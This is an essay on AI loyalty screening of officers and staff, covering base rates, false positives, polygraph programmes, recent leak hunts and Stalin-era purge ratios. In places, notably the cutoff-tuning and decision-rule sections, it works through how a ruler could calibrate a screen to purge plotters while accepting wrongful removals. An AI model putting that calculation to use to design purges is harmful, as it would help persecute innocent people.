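# AI loyalty screening, false positives, and rulers who accept wrongful purges

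## Why a loyalty screen flags mostly loyal people

Loyalty screening means scoring every member of a group, such as an officer corps or the staff of a ministry, for the chance that they are or will become disloyal. States did it with informers, personnel files and interviews long before computers. Machine learning reduces the work involved, because software can read every message an officer sends, weigh it alongside that officer's contacts, movements and service record, and repeat this for the whole corps. This is useful to a ruler who fears a coup or who plans to give orders that many soldiers would rather refuse.

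Dangerous disloyalty is usually rare, and even a good test for something rare raises more false alarms than true ones. Some people who think about AI and authoritarian rule conclude that these false alarms limit what a ruler can do with a loyalty screen. Others reply that they limit only a ruler who minds purging innocent people (a purge being any removal of people from their posts for suspected disloyalty, by dismissal, prison or death). Another argument is that wrongful purges weaken the ruler in ways that accuracy figures don't measure.

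### Why rulers depend on people who hide their views

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how small groups might use AI to seize a state, observes, "Even dictators rely on others to maintain their power." They need people to serve as soldiers and clerks. The report warns that advanced AI could end this dependence, because a head of state could fill those posts with systems loyal to one person. But as long as people hold the posts, the ruler's safety depends on which of them will obey in a crisis.

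The record suggests that rulers are right to look for threats among insiders. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined authoritarian leaders who lost office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders (members of the inner circle, the government or the repressive apparatus) removed 205, a little over two thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. The count shows who usually removes rulers who are forced out, but it doesn't measure how often insiders turn on a ruler, because it excludes leaders who died of natural causes or handed over power by the rules.

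Uprisings also depend on insiders. When crowds turned on the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu in December 1989, he ordered the security forces to disperse them. The protests spread across the country, and in Svolik's account, the army then refused to keep using force. Within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest, and he was executed after a summary military trial. The soldiers had not plotted against him, but their refusal to obey was enough to bring him down.

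Defection here means acting against the ruler when it matters, either by joining a plot or by refusing an order the ruler depends on. An official who only grumbles about the ruler at home has not defected and may never do so. This distinction affects every number below, because grumblers can be common in a corps where plotters are very rare.

An officer who is asked whether he is loyal will say yes. The economist Ronald Wintrobe based what he called the dictator's dilemma on this problem. The more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler learns about what they think. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models this idea with a ruler who is either popular or unpopular and cannot tell which. A popular ruler always receives public signs of support, and an unpopular one is more likely to receive them the more repressive the regime is, because frightened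 people cheer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler starts out thinking there is a 50% chance he is popular. In a mild regime, where an unpopular ruler would still get cheers 10% of the time, cheering raises his estimate to 91%. Where fear has raised that 10% to 90%, the same cheering raises his estimate only to 53%. The model concerns citizens, but officers risk their careers as well as their liberty, so the reasoning should apply at least as strongly to them.

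In the model, an uninformed ruler can mobilize his forces against a threat that may not exist, which Gehlbach and colleagues describe as risking an error of commission, or he can hold back and risk an error of omission. He risks the same two errors with each officer he screens for loyalty. Screening appeals to him because it draws on what officers do when they are not performing for him.

### What the software would score

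The components of an AI loyalty screen already exist. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) lists several abilities that state surveillance systems already use and that language models now offer to anyone, including text classification, sentiment analysis, social network analysis and named entity recognition (finding the names of people and places in text). In an officer corps, the text tools would sort messages by topic and attitude. Network analysis would map who talks to whom and pick out, say, a colonel who has begun to call a dismissed general. Phone location could show that the two of them met. A model would then combine all of this with missed promotions and foreign travel from the service record to give each officer one score.

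Evidence that governments already use AI to screen their own staff for loyalty is thinner, and some of it is contested. In April 2025, Reuters reported (*Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*) that Trump appointees had told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to look for hostile language about Trump or Musk in staff communications. Reuters could not confirm that the system was in use. The agency later said it was not using AI in personnel decisions it made with Musk's team, but did not directly answer the question about surveillance.

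A more ordinary reason for screening records is a shortage of staff. Defense News' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had two people checking 27,000 research awards for ties to foreign adversaries, and has now ordered a search for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring capabilities". Former intelligence officials and academics warned in the same article that software confuses the timing and nature of research partnerships and could mistake a harmless co-author for a spy.

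Some tools try to detect loyalty from the body. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty of ruling party members* (July 2022) described a video from a science centre in Hefei. It showed a device that combined facial expressions, brain-wave readings and skin conductivity, and was supposed to measure how far Communist Party members "feel grateful to the CCP, do as it tells them and follow its lead". The post soon disappeared from Weibo. In the United States, Defense News' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) reports that declassified slides show years of Pentagon-backed work on AI that looks for deception in language. One slide lists a goal of 75% accuracy for software that interprets an interviewee's feelings. The responsible agency now says its current effort doesn't use language models or analyse faces or voices.

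Whether any of these signals track disloyalty is a separate matter. For the arithmetic, it is enough to suppose that some of them do.

### The sum for 100,000 officers

Take an army with 100,000 officers, of whom 100 would join a plot against the ruler. The base rate is the share of the screened group that really is disloyal, in whatever sense the screen aims to detect. Here it is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. (That is an assumption, chosen to make the numbers easy. No ruler knows the real figure.)

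The software scores every officer and flags those above a cutoff. Its sensitivity is the share of disloyal people it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of loyal people it flags. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 officers are plotters, and that the screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, which would be impressive for a trait that people work hard to conceal. It would flag 90 of the plotters and 4,995 of the 99,900 loyal officers.

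The list has 5,085 names, and 90 of them belong to plotters. The share of flagged people who are disloyal is the screen's precision, which medical statisticians call positive predictive value. Here it is 90 divided by 5,085, or 1.8%, so the screen flags about 55 loyal officers for every plotter.

Bayes' theorem is the general rule behind this sum. In words: the chance that a flagged person is disloyal equals the flags that land on disloyal people divided by all the flags. Write s for sensitivity, p for the base rate and f for the false positive rate, and it becomes

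precision = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The numerator, sp, is the fraction of the whole corps that is both disloyal and flagged, 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. The term f(1 − p) is the fraction that is loyal but flagged, 0.05 × 0.999 = 0.04995. Dividing 0.0009 by the sum of the two gives 0.018 again. Most flagged officers are loyal because there are 999 loyal officers for every plotter, so even a small fraction of them outnumbers the plotters.

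The same rule is easier to apply in one's head as odds. Before the screen, the odds that a given officer is a plotter are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Here that is 90% divided by 5%, or 18, so the odds after a flag are 18 to 999, roughly 1 to 55. A flag is real evidence, but a flagged officer is still very probably loyal because the odds that he was a plotter were so low to begin with.

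A much better screen, with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, flags 99 plotters and 999 loyal officers. Its likelihood ratio is 99, but only 9% of its flags are correct. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1%, the screen would flag 99 plotters and about 100 loyal officers, so a flag would be about as likely to be wrong as right. With one plotter per thousand officers, a flag is more likely right than wrong only if the likelihood ratio exceeds 999.

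### Why "95% accurate" misleads

When nearly everyone is loyal, a screen's overall accuracy mostly reflects how rarely it flags people. Among 100,000 officers, 100 of them plotters, the screen with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate classifies 90 plotters and 94,905 loyal officers correctly, so a vendor could truthfully call it 95% accurate. Software that flagged nobody would be 99.9% accurate and miss every plotter.

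Another mistake is to read "95% accurate" as "95% of the people it flags are guilty". In this example, the screen flags 5% of loyal officers, and 98% of the officers it flags are loyal. A hurried official could easily confuse the two figures, but the first is a share of all loyal officers and the second is a share of everyone flagged.

The base rate drives that gap. The table applies the formula to the same three screens in groups with more or fewer disloyal people.

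| Disloyal share of the group | Precision at 90% sensitivity, 5% false positives | Precision at 99% and 1% | Precision at 99% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |

The odds that a flagged person is disloyal are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the two factors count equally, but the base rate usually matters more because it varies more. A garrison where an informer has already reported a conspiracy might have one plotter in ten, while the officer corps as a whole has one in a thousand. That difference changes the odds by a factor of more than a hundred. Improving the test yields much less. Perfect sensitivity, with the false positive rate left at 5%, would raise precision from 1.8% to a little under 2%. For the same reason, the National Research Council's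 *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) called the base rate "by far the most important" factor in screening.

Weaker tests do worse. Suppose a screen for plotters had 75% sensitivity and a 25% false positive rate. It would flag 75 plotters and 24,975 loyal officers, so only 0.3% of the people it flagged would be plotters. These rates are borrowed from the Pentagon slide, whose figure was for reading feelings, not finding plotters. Results are also worse in larger populations where threats are rarer. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a 99% accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and conclude that it would falsely flag thousands. If 99% accurate means a 1% false positive rate, it would falsely flag about 10,000 people, or a thousand for each real threat.

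### Moving the cutoff and adding data

A ruler unhappy with 4,995 wrong names can raise the cutoff without changing the software, but the screen will then miss more plotters. Suppose the scores of loyal officers and of plotters form two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one cutoff yields the 90% sensitivity and 5% false positive rate above. Raising the cutoff until only 1% of loyal officers are flagged lowers sensitivity to about 73%. The screen then flags 73 plotters and 999 loyal officers, for a precision near 7%. Raising it again until the false positive rate is 0.1% brings precision to 30%, but the screen then misses more than half of the plotters.

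Lowering the cutoff catches more plotters but also flags more loyal officers. At a false positive rate of 20%, the same software catches 98 plotters and flags 19,980 loyal officers. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma", which seems right as a description of the mathematics, because for software of a given quality, fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other. Reducing both takes better software, or a lower cutoff followed by a second, independent check on everyone flagged. Adding the second check without lowering the cutoff would not reduce both, because the check can only remove names from the list, not find plotters the first screen missed.

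More data sometimes improves surveillance software, but it can also make it worse. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) explains why. Suppose a system watches 1,000 indicators per person, such as places visited, payments made and messages sent, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one of them by coincidence. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is then about one in 30 decillion, so such a match would seem to prove guilt. But a working system may flag anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average and has a 0.0226% chance of matching 15 or more, which produces about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people.

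This would be a very good false positive rate for an officer corps, flagging about 23 of the 99,900 loyal officers. But if the operator doubles the indicators to 2,000 and keeps the cutoff at 15 matches, a loyal officer will match ten by chance on average. Pollanen's formula then gives a false positive rate of about 8.3%, or more than 8,000 loyal officers. Raising the cutoff to 23 matches would remove most of these false positives, but any plotter who matches between 15 and 22 indicators would then go unflagged. The extra data helps only if the new indicators separate plotters from everyone else. If they just record more places a person might innocently have been, they only add noise.

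Individual officers can face the same problem without any change to the system. A military attaché, whose job involves meeting foreigners, might match indicators at twice the usual rate and so have an 8.3% risk of a false flag, compared with 0.02% for a colleague in a supply depot. This simplified example treats coincidences as independent and counts matches instead of weighing them. Pollanen argues that correlation between indicators makes false alerts worse, but his analysis of false alerts does not cover how many real targets such a system would catch.

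### What happens if the ruler removes everyone on the list

These numbers seem like a reason to reject the screen, but not to a ruler who doesn't care whether any particular officer is guilty and simply removes all 5,085 who were flagged.

The ruler loses 5.1% of his officers, but the purge removes 90 of the 100 plotters. Ten plotters remain among 94,915 officers, or about one in 9,500, down from one in 1,000. A random purge of the same size would remove five plotters on average. To remove 90 plotters at random, he would have to dismiss around 90,000 officers, which would leave him without a functioning army.

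| Screen | Officers removed | Plotters among them | Plotters in a random purge of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 5% false positives | 5,085 | 90 | 5 |
| 99% sensitivity, 1% false positives | 1,098 | 99 | 1 |
| 99% sensitivity, 0.1% false positives | 199 | 99 | 0.2 |

The ratio between the last two columns in the top row, about 18, is the screen's precision divided by the base rate. Only 1.8% of the people the screen flags are disloyal, so a flag is poor proof of guilt. But a flagged person is still nearly 18 times as likely to be disloyal as someone picked at random, which matters to a ruler choosing between this purge and a random one.

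The removal rate is the share of the whole group that the ruler removes. If he acts on every flag and disloyalty is rare, almost everyone he removes is a false positive, so the removal rate is almost exactly the false positive rate, however few plotters there are. Suppose the corps had held ten plotters instead of 100. The screen with 90% sensitivity and 5% false positives would flag nine of them and about 5,000 loyal officers. Precision would drop tenfold, to 0.18%, but the ruler would still lose about 5% of his corps and catch nine plotters in ten. The rarity of disloyalty therefore makes a flag poor evidence of guilt, but it has almost no effect on how many officers he loses by acting on every flag. It does reduce what he gains, since he removes the same 5,000 loyal officers to be rid of nine enemies instead of 90.

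This analysis assumes that the purge changes only who is in the corps. But the 94,915 officers who remain might come to feel differently about the ruler, the new officers might be worse than those they replace, and the army might not be able to spare 5% of its officers.

The effect of low precision depends on who uses the list. A government that has to defend each dismissal in court would lose about 98 of every 100 cases if the judges learned the truth. A security service that investigates before it acts would have to open 5,085 files. If each file takes one investigator a month, that is a year's work for 424 people, most of it spent on loyal officers. A ruler who answers to no court and orders no investigation has neither problem, so low precision may not stop him from purging everyone on the list.

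## The view that false positives limit loyalty screening

The fullest case for this view is about the polygraph, which records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In 1999 the US Department of Energy, fearing that China had stolen secrets from its nuclear weapons laboratories, began using it to screen staff in its high-risk programmes. The department also asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, whether such tests could pick out spies. The council's committee concluded that they were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on. Its reasoning applies to any test of similar accuracy, including software that scores officers for loyalty.

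### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The committee wanted a measure of accuracy that would not change when an examiner moved the cutoff, so it borrowed one from signal detection theory. The measure starts with a graph of the test's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every cutoff, from one so high that the test flags nobody to one so low that it flags everybody. The points form a curve, and the accuracy index is the area under it. Guessing gives an index of 0.5, and a perfect test has an index of 1.0. The index is also the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen honest person.

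An index of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of results are right. It is also a generous figure for a polygraph. The research data that the National Research Council analysed had a median index of 0.86, and the committee thought that even those studies overstated accuracy in real use, partly because people who lie about a mock crime have little to lose. Screening is even harder because an examiner who doesn't know what a person might be hiding has to ask vague questions, and two people with the same minor lapse on their conscience may react to them quite differently.

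The committee assumed 0.90 anyway and imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. The table shows what happens at three cutoffs.

| Spies the test catches | Employees flagged | Innocent people flagged per spy caught | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1,606 | 200 | 2 |
| 5 of 10 | 345 | 68 | 5 |
| 2 of 10 | 41 | about 20 | 8 |

The committee called a cutoff that catches most spies "suspicious" and one that accuses few people "friendly". The friendly cutoff in the bottom row wrongly flags only 39 people but misses eight spies. A less accurate test would flag many more innocent people at the suspicious cutoff. With an index of 0.80, catching eight spies would mean flagging about 3,600 innocent people, or about 450 per spy caught, if the scores follow the same kind of bell curves that the committee assumed. A screen that catches 90% of plotters and flags 5% of loyal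 officers, like the one imagined for an army of 100,000, has an index of about 0.98, far higher than the committee expected from a polygraph.

American agencies seemed to prefer friendly cutoffs. The Department of Defense reported that 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence tests, about 3%, produced a significant reaction or an admission. After the FBI discovered that its agent Robert Hanssen had been a spy, it tested about 700 of its staff, and fewer than 1% of the results remained unresolved. Hanssen had spied for 15 years, and the committee thought that three such tests in that time would most likely not have caught him.

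### What the errors cost an agency

At the suspicious cutoff, the agency has 1,606 names and cannot tell from the polygraph which eight belong to spies. It must either investigate all of them or, as the National Research Council put it, end or interrupt the careers of hundreds of innocent people to stop one possible spy. A commission led by the former FBI director William Webster found that the CIA, faced with this choice, had accumulated several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. In practice this meant suspending the officers concerned, sometimes for years, and the commission called the effect on morale "devastating".

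Losing an employee does more harm than turning away an applicant. A weapons scientist has spent years learning things that only the job teaches, and a replacement starts without that knowledge, so the National Research Council counted possible damage to national security among the harms of a wrongful accusation. An agency can also lose people it never accuses, because some good candidates will not apply and some good employees will leave if they think a machine might label them disloyal.

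Screening can also create false confidence in the people who pass. Officials in several agencies seemed to believe that a pass cleared someone of suspicion. In the committee's example, the friendly cutoff passes 9,959 people, eight of them spies, so the chance that an employee who passes is a spy falls only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250. Even at the suspicious cutoff, it falls only to about 1 in 4,200. Nearly everyone was innocent to begin with, so a pass adds little information about any one person. An agency that relaxes its other precautions because its staff have all passed may end up less safe than if it had never tested them.

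The National Research Council's committee did see benefits of polygraph testing that do not depend on accuracy. In one experiment it cites, researchers gave students the answers to a test in advance and later asked whether they had received them. One student in 20 admitted it when simply asked, but 13 in 20 did when connected to a fake lie detector. A polygraph may likewise deter spies or prompt confessions because people believe it works. The committee accepted this as a possible reason to test staff, though it had little direct evidence on deterrence and expected the effect to fade as people learned that the test was unreliable.

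### What the Department of Energy did

The department's own examiners thought the programme worked well. Of the first 2,000 people they tested, 85 reacted strongly enough to need further testing, and all 85 eventually admitted to some minor breach, such as "pillow talk" about classified work. Some officials counted this as 85 successes. But the committee had often heard that almost everyone with a security clearance has broken some minor rule, so examiners might have obtained the same confessions from people who passed. If the aim was to catch spies, all 85 were false positives, unless one of them was hiding something worse. A loyalty screen could look accurate for the same reason. If a security service questions flagged officers hard enough, it will probably find that most of them have complained about the ruler at some point.

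The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) reports that the programme began with about 800 employees and that Congress then passed laws to expand it, at one stage to 13,000. In April 2003, after the committee had published its findings, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed to keep screening. He argued that the department used a bad result only as a reason to investigate, never to punish, as the committee had recommended for any agency that insisted on using polygraphs. The chairman and the ranking minority member of the Senate energy committee both objected, and laboratory scientists had been criticising the tests for years. By September the department's deputy secretary was recommending a cut from potentially more than 20,000 people to about 4,500.

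The final rule, in October 2006, went further. It ended routine screening and limited tests to people with a specific reason to take one, such as signs of unreported foreign contacts or a request from another agency, plus a small number chosen at random. The department expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006–2007.

This is good evidence that false positives can shrink a screening programme, but they weren't the only cause. The department at first continued the programme despite the findings. It changed course after senators with power over it had complained and Congress had passed a law requiring it to take the committee's work into account. The scientists could also criticise the programme openly, and many had skills that other employers wanted.

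### Polygraphs against leaks since 2025

None of this ended the use of polygraphs on government staff. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025), FBI director Kash Patel told the bureau in April 2025 to start testing employees to find out who was leaking to the press. Some questions apparently concerned loyalty to Patel. Marcus, in *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty*, relays a New York Times report that examiners asked one senior employee whether they had said anything negative about Patel. ProPublica (2025) reported that Patel had waived polygraph screening for his own deputy and other senior staff. An FBI spokesman called the ProPublica article "riddled with falsehoods" and denied that the people it named had failed tests.

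In May 2026, MS NOW reported another round of polygraph tests on more than two dozen people, including members of Patel's security detail (Lyn, 2026, *FBI director ordered polygraph tests on over 2 dozen staffers*). Patel told the Senate that he did not order any polygraph tests, but several people familiar with the tests told the New York Times that he had, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

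That summer, the Pentagon polygraphed people higher up the ranks. Swan, Entous and Haberman, in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*, report that investigators asked roughly 50 officers and civilians whether they had given journalists classified information, including about munitions shortages in the war with Iran. Two sources told CBS News that nobody failed the questions about leaks (*Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*).

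The examiners probably used a much friendlier cutoff than the suspicious one in the committee's example, which gives each innocent person a 16% chance of failing. With the suspicious cutoff, the chance of all 50 people passing would be about 1 in 6,000, even if all were innocent. A real leaker would also have had a good chance of passing with the friendlier cutoff. The odds for investigators were otherwise better here than in routine screening, because they were looking for the source of a known leak among a few people with access. If one of the 50 was the leaker, the base rate was 2%, and the suspicious cutoff would have flagged about eight innocent people and probably the leaker.

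Leak hunters may use polygraphs mainly to pressure people rather than to detect the leaker. Brian O'Neill, who took about a dozen polygraphs in a 27-year CIA career, argues in Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026) that the test's power lies in getting people to confess. He describes applicants who volunteered old drug use or undeclared relationships after an examiner hinted at an anomaly. The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the attorney general's chief of staff told political appointees at the Justice Department that one of them was a leaker and gave them 48 hours to own up or possibly face a polygraph. Such a threat works through fear, and a test with many false positives gives innocent people reason to fear it too.

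### The same argument about terrorists

In 2006 the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that the US government could not find terrorists by searching everyone's calls, messages and purchases for suspicious patterns. The engineer Jeff Jonas and the policy analyst Jim Harper made a similar case that year in a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Part of the argument is the same base-rate problem, applied to terrorists instead of spies.

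Jonas and Harper put more weight on the lack of data for such software to learn from. Credit card companies can train software to spot fraud because they see huge numbers of frauds every year, and a false alarm requires little more than a phone call to a customer. Terrorist attacks are too few and too varied to give software a reliable pattern, and each false alarm takes up an investigator's time. Coup plots seem closer to terrorism in this respect, since few armies have caught enough plotters to train software on, and those they did catch may differ from the ones they missed.

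### Which of these limits bind a purge-tolerant ruler

Some of these arguments only work if someone can make the ruler justify his decisions. American courts generally don't admit polygraph results, and a statute barred the Department of Energy from punishing anyone because of a test result unless it had made reasonable efforts to check the result by other means. But even these rules have mostly restricted how agencies use the results and have not stopped them from testing.

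A purge-tolerant ruler (one who will remove many loyal people to be rid of one disloyal person) can also get around the shortage of investigators by purging suspects without investigating them. But a plotter whom nobody questions cannot lead him to the rest of the plot. AI that investigated cheaply might solve this problem.

False confidence can hurt such a ruler as much as it hurts an American agency, and perhaps more. The two spies who pass at the suspicious cutoff stay in their posts, and a ruler who thinks the purge has made him safe may stop watching for them. If he never investigates the people he removes, he also never learns how many were guilty, so he can't tell a good screen from a useless one until a plot succeeds. This gives him a reason to keep his other precautions, but not much reason to call off the purge. The lack of past plotters to learn from is also still a problem, since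 it affects how well the screen works, whatever he is willing to do with the results.

Losing skilled people is the hardest limit for a ruler to avoid, and the size of the loss depends on the quality of the test. To remove eight of the ten spies in the committee's example, he would have to dismiss 16% of the staff. If he settled for removing five, he would lose about 3.5%. With the much better screen imagined for the officer corps, he would lose about 5%. The harm depends on the job. The committee noted that a nuclear physicist is harder to replace than a baggage screener, and a ruler who needs his pilots and engineers may find even 5% too many.

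## The view that a ruler who accepts wrongful purges is not limited

Losing 5% of an officer corps would weaken the army, but a successful coup would remove the ruler from office and perhaps kill him. On this view, he can use precision only to estimate how many loyal officers a purge will remove, and he still has to decide whether to accept that loss. A flag that is wrong 98 times in 100 may be worth acting on if the other two officers are dangerous enough.

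Harrison (2005), an economic historian, applies this reasoning to Stalin in *Stalin and Our Times*. He expects a ruler who dislikes risk to err on the side of suspicion. He doesn't say how suspicious such a ruler would be, but a short calculation can show this.

### When removing a suspect is the cheaper mistake

Suppose the ruler is deciding whether to remove an officer. Let W be the ruler's loss from removing the officer if the officer is loyal, including the officer's skills and the trouble of replacing him. Let M be the ruler's loss from keeping the officer if he is a plotter, and let p be the probability that he is one, given the screen's findings.

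If the ruler removes the officer, he makes a mistake only if the officer was loyal, so on average removal costs him (1 − p)W. If he keeps the officer, he makes a mistake only if the officer was a plotter, which on average costs him pM. Removal is the cheaper choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, which is the same as

p / (1 − p) > W / M

The ruler should remove anyone whose odds of disloyalty exceed the harm he suffers from a wrongful removal divided by the harm he suffers from a missed plotter. If the two mistakes harm him equally, he removes only people who are more likely disloyal than loyal. If a missed plotter harms him 100 times as much, he removes anyone whose odds of disloyalty are higher than 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%.

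The ruler can also use the rule to work out how good a screen he needs, because a flag multiplies the base-rate odds by the screen's likelihood ratio. With one plotter per 1,000 officers, the odds start at 1 to 999, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed 999 times W/M. The table shows how quickly this requirement drops as he becomes more willing to lose loyal officers.

| Loyal officers he would lose to be rid of one plotter | Lowest chance of disloyalty at which he removes someone | Likelihood ratio he needs at 1 plotter per 1,000 |
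|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 999 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 100 |
| 19 | 5% | 53 |
| 56 | 1.8% | 18 |
| 100 | 1% | 10 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 1 |

The bottom row is absurd, because a likelihood ratio of 1 means that the screen's result is no evidence of disloyalty. A ruler with that exchange rate would remove officers without any evidence until he had no army. The rule gives this result because it treats W as fixed. Dismissing the first loyal officer loses him a salary's worth of training, but dismissing the fifty-thousandth may lose him the next war. The rule therefore works fairly well for small purges but poorly for large ones.

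W is hard to estimate for a real ruler. Weber, Castaneda Dower and Markevich, in *The Value of a Statistical Life in a Dictatorship*, used regional differences in the number of victims of the Great Terror, Stalin's campaign of mass arrests and executions in 1937–38, to estimate how much he valued a citizen's life. Their estimate was $43,151, about 6% of the figure for the United States in the 1940s. The method assumes that Stalin consistently traded lives for security, which is part of what is in dispute, and he could probably replace an ordinary citizen more easily than a trained officer. Still, their estimate of W is low but above zero.

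Harrison suggests a reason why a ruler might lose even less from wrongful punishments. If officers know that he weighs what he would lose by each punishment, they can work out what defiance he would not find worth punishing. A ruler who seems not to care about these losses gets more obedience. Some wrongful punishments might then gain him more than he loses, though Harrison also thinks that repression beyond a certain point loses the ruler some loyal support.

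### What Stalin and Yezhov reportedly said

*Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) quotes two Soviet leaders on how many innocent people they would accept losing. It quotes Stalin as saying that the goal is achieved "even if only 5 percent of those killed are truly enemies", and Nikolai Yezhov, who ran the NKVD (the Soviet secret police) during the Great Terror, as telling his officers in March 1937 that it is "better that ten innocent people should suffer than one spy get away".

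Both remarks are less well sourced than their fame suggests. For Stalin's remark about killing, Gregory and colleagues cite a 2003 history of Stalinism by the German historian Jörg Baberowski. They also quote a similar remark from a published collection of secret police documents, but that one is about tip-offs. Stalin wanted people to report anything wrong at work, and thought the reports useful even if they were right only 5% of the time. A false report takes up some of an investigator's time, and it becomes a wrongful purge only if the police act on it without checking. The remark about killing may be a historian's stronger version of the one about reports, or Stalin may have said both.

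The source cited for Yezhov's remark is a 2003 book by Simon Sebag Montefiore. The website Communist Crimes, also a secondary source, has a longer version in which Yezhov warns a group of secret policemen that there will be "some innocent victims".

There is better evidence that Yezhov said something of the kind. *The Great Terror*, a chapter of Jansen and Petrov's (2002) biography of him, describes a July 1937 meeting at which he briefed regional NKVD chiefs on the coming mass arrests. Nobody seems to have left a verbatim record, but one of the chiefs, A. I. Uspenskii, testified in April 1939 that Yezhov had called the deaths of a certain number of innocent people "inevitable". According to two other sources, he said that an extra thousand people shot would be no "big deal".

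Uspenskii was under investigation when he said this and had an obvious reason to blame his old boss. Another chief, S. N. Mironov, testified after his own arrest that the NKVD had arrested the colleagues whom Yezhov criticised at the meeting, but Jansen and Petrov found that two of them were promoted that autumn. So the testimony isn't reliable in detail, but several better-sourced accounts agree that Yezhov expected innocent deaths and accepted them. None of those accounts includes a ratio. The 5% and the ten-to-one are useful examples of how far a ruler might go, but it would be a mistake to treat them as Soviet policy.

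### Would a loyalty screen satisfy them?

Stalin's 5% means 19 innocent victims for every real enemy, so it is the more permissive of the two. With one plotter per 1,000 officers, a screen needs a likelihood ratio of about 53 to meet it. Yezhov's ten-to-one needs a ratio of about 100. (Read literally, Yezhov only said that ten innocents were better than one escaped spy. He might have accepted twenty.)

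The screen with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate has a ratio of 18 and fails both tests by a wide margin. The screen with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate has a ratio of 99. It easily passes Stalin's 5% test but narrowly fails Yezhov's ten-to-one test, because it flags 10.1 loyal officers for each plotter. Even rulers as ruthless as these remarks imply would have reason to reject a screen that many people would call very accurate.

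But they would be rejecting the list, and a ruler can shorten it by raising the cutoff. The earlier screen flagged 90% of plotters and 5% of loyal officers. With the same bell-curve scores as before, raising the cutoff until the screen flags about 1.5% of loyal officers gives a list of 77 plotters and roughly 1,470 loyal officers, so plotters make up Stalin's 5%. Raising it until the screen flags about 0.7% gives 68 plotters and 675 loyal officers, which is Yezhov's ratio of ten loyal officers to one plotter. The same software that failed both tests can therefore pass them. At Yezhov's ratio it would still catch two thirds of the plotters while removing less than 1% of the corps, so the limit is real but mild for a ruler with software this good.

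The rule limits him more if he applies it officer by officer, as the derivation says he should, because an officer who only just made the list is less suspicious than the average flagged officer. At the cutoff that flags 5% of loyal officers, the odds that a flagged officer is a plotter are about 1 to 55 on average, but only about 1 to 590 for an officer exactly on the line. A ruler who would remove at most ten loyal officers to catch one plotter shouldn't remove the officer on the line. He should keep raising the cutoff until the odds for the last officer on the list reach 1 to 10. The list then has about 166 names, 46 of them plotters, and more than half of the plotters keep their posts.

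The ruler could also widen the definition of an enemy. Stalin's deputy Vyacheslav Molotov later defended the terror for punishing "many who vacillated" as well as actual enemies, because the waverers might have deserted in a war. "So what if one or two extra heads were chopped off," he added, in a passage that Harrison quotes. Waverers are more common than plotters. If one officer in 100 counts as disloyal, the likelihood ratio needed falls to about 5 to meet Stalin's 5% and about 10 to meet Yezhov's ten-to-one, so the screen with a ratio of 18 meets both standards.

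The lower ratios come partly from treating waverers as if they were as dangerous as plotters. If missing a waverer harms the ruler a tenth as much as missing a plotter, he should accept only a tenth as many wrongful removals to be rid of one, and the ratios he needs rise back to about 52 and 99. A ruler who widens the definition to include waverers, but accepts as many wrongful removals for each of them as he would for a plotter, purges more people for less benefit.

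### A model of Stalin's terror

The cutoff rule treats every missed plotter as equally harmful to the ruler. The economists Gregory, Schröder and Sonin assume instead that a ruler can survive a certain number of enemies and falls if there are more. They wanted to explain why Stalin had so many innocent people killed without supposing that he was mad. In the abstract of their 2011 journal article, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, they write that a rational dictator with poor information about his enemies will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not enemies.

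In the model, a share *a* of the population are enemies who would join a revolt, and the rest are "passive". A revolt succeeds only if *a* is above some level *t*, which is higher for a ruler with a firm grip on the army and the police. So a ruler has to act if *a* is greater than *t*. The secret police label everyone as an enemy or as passive, and the label is right with the same probability for both groups. If that probability is 90%, the police have a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%.

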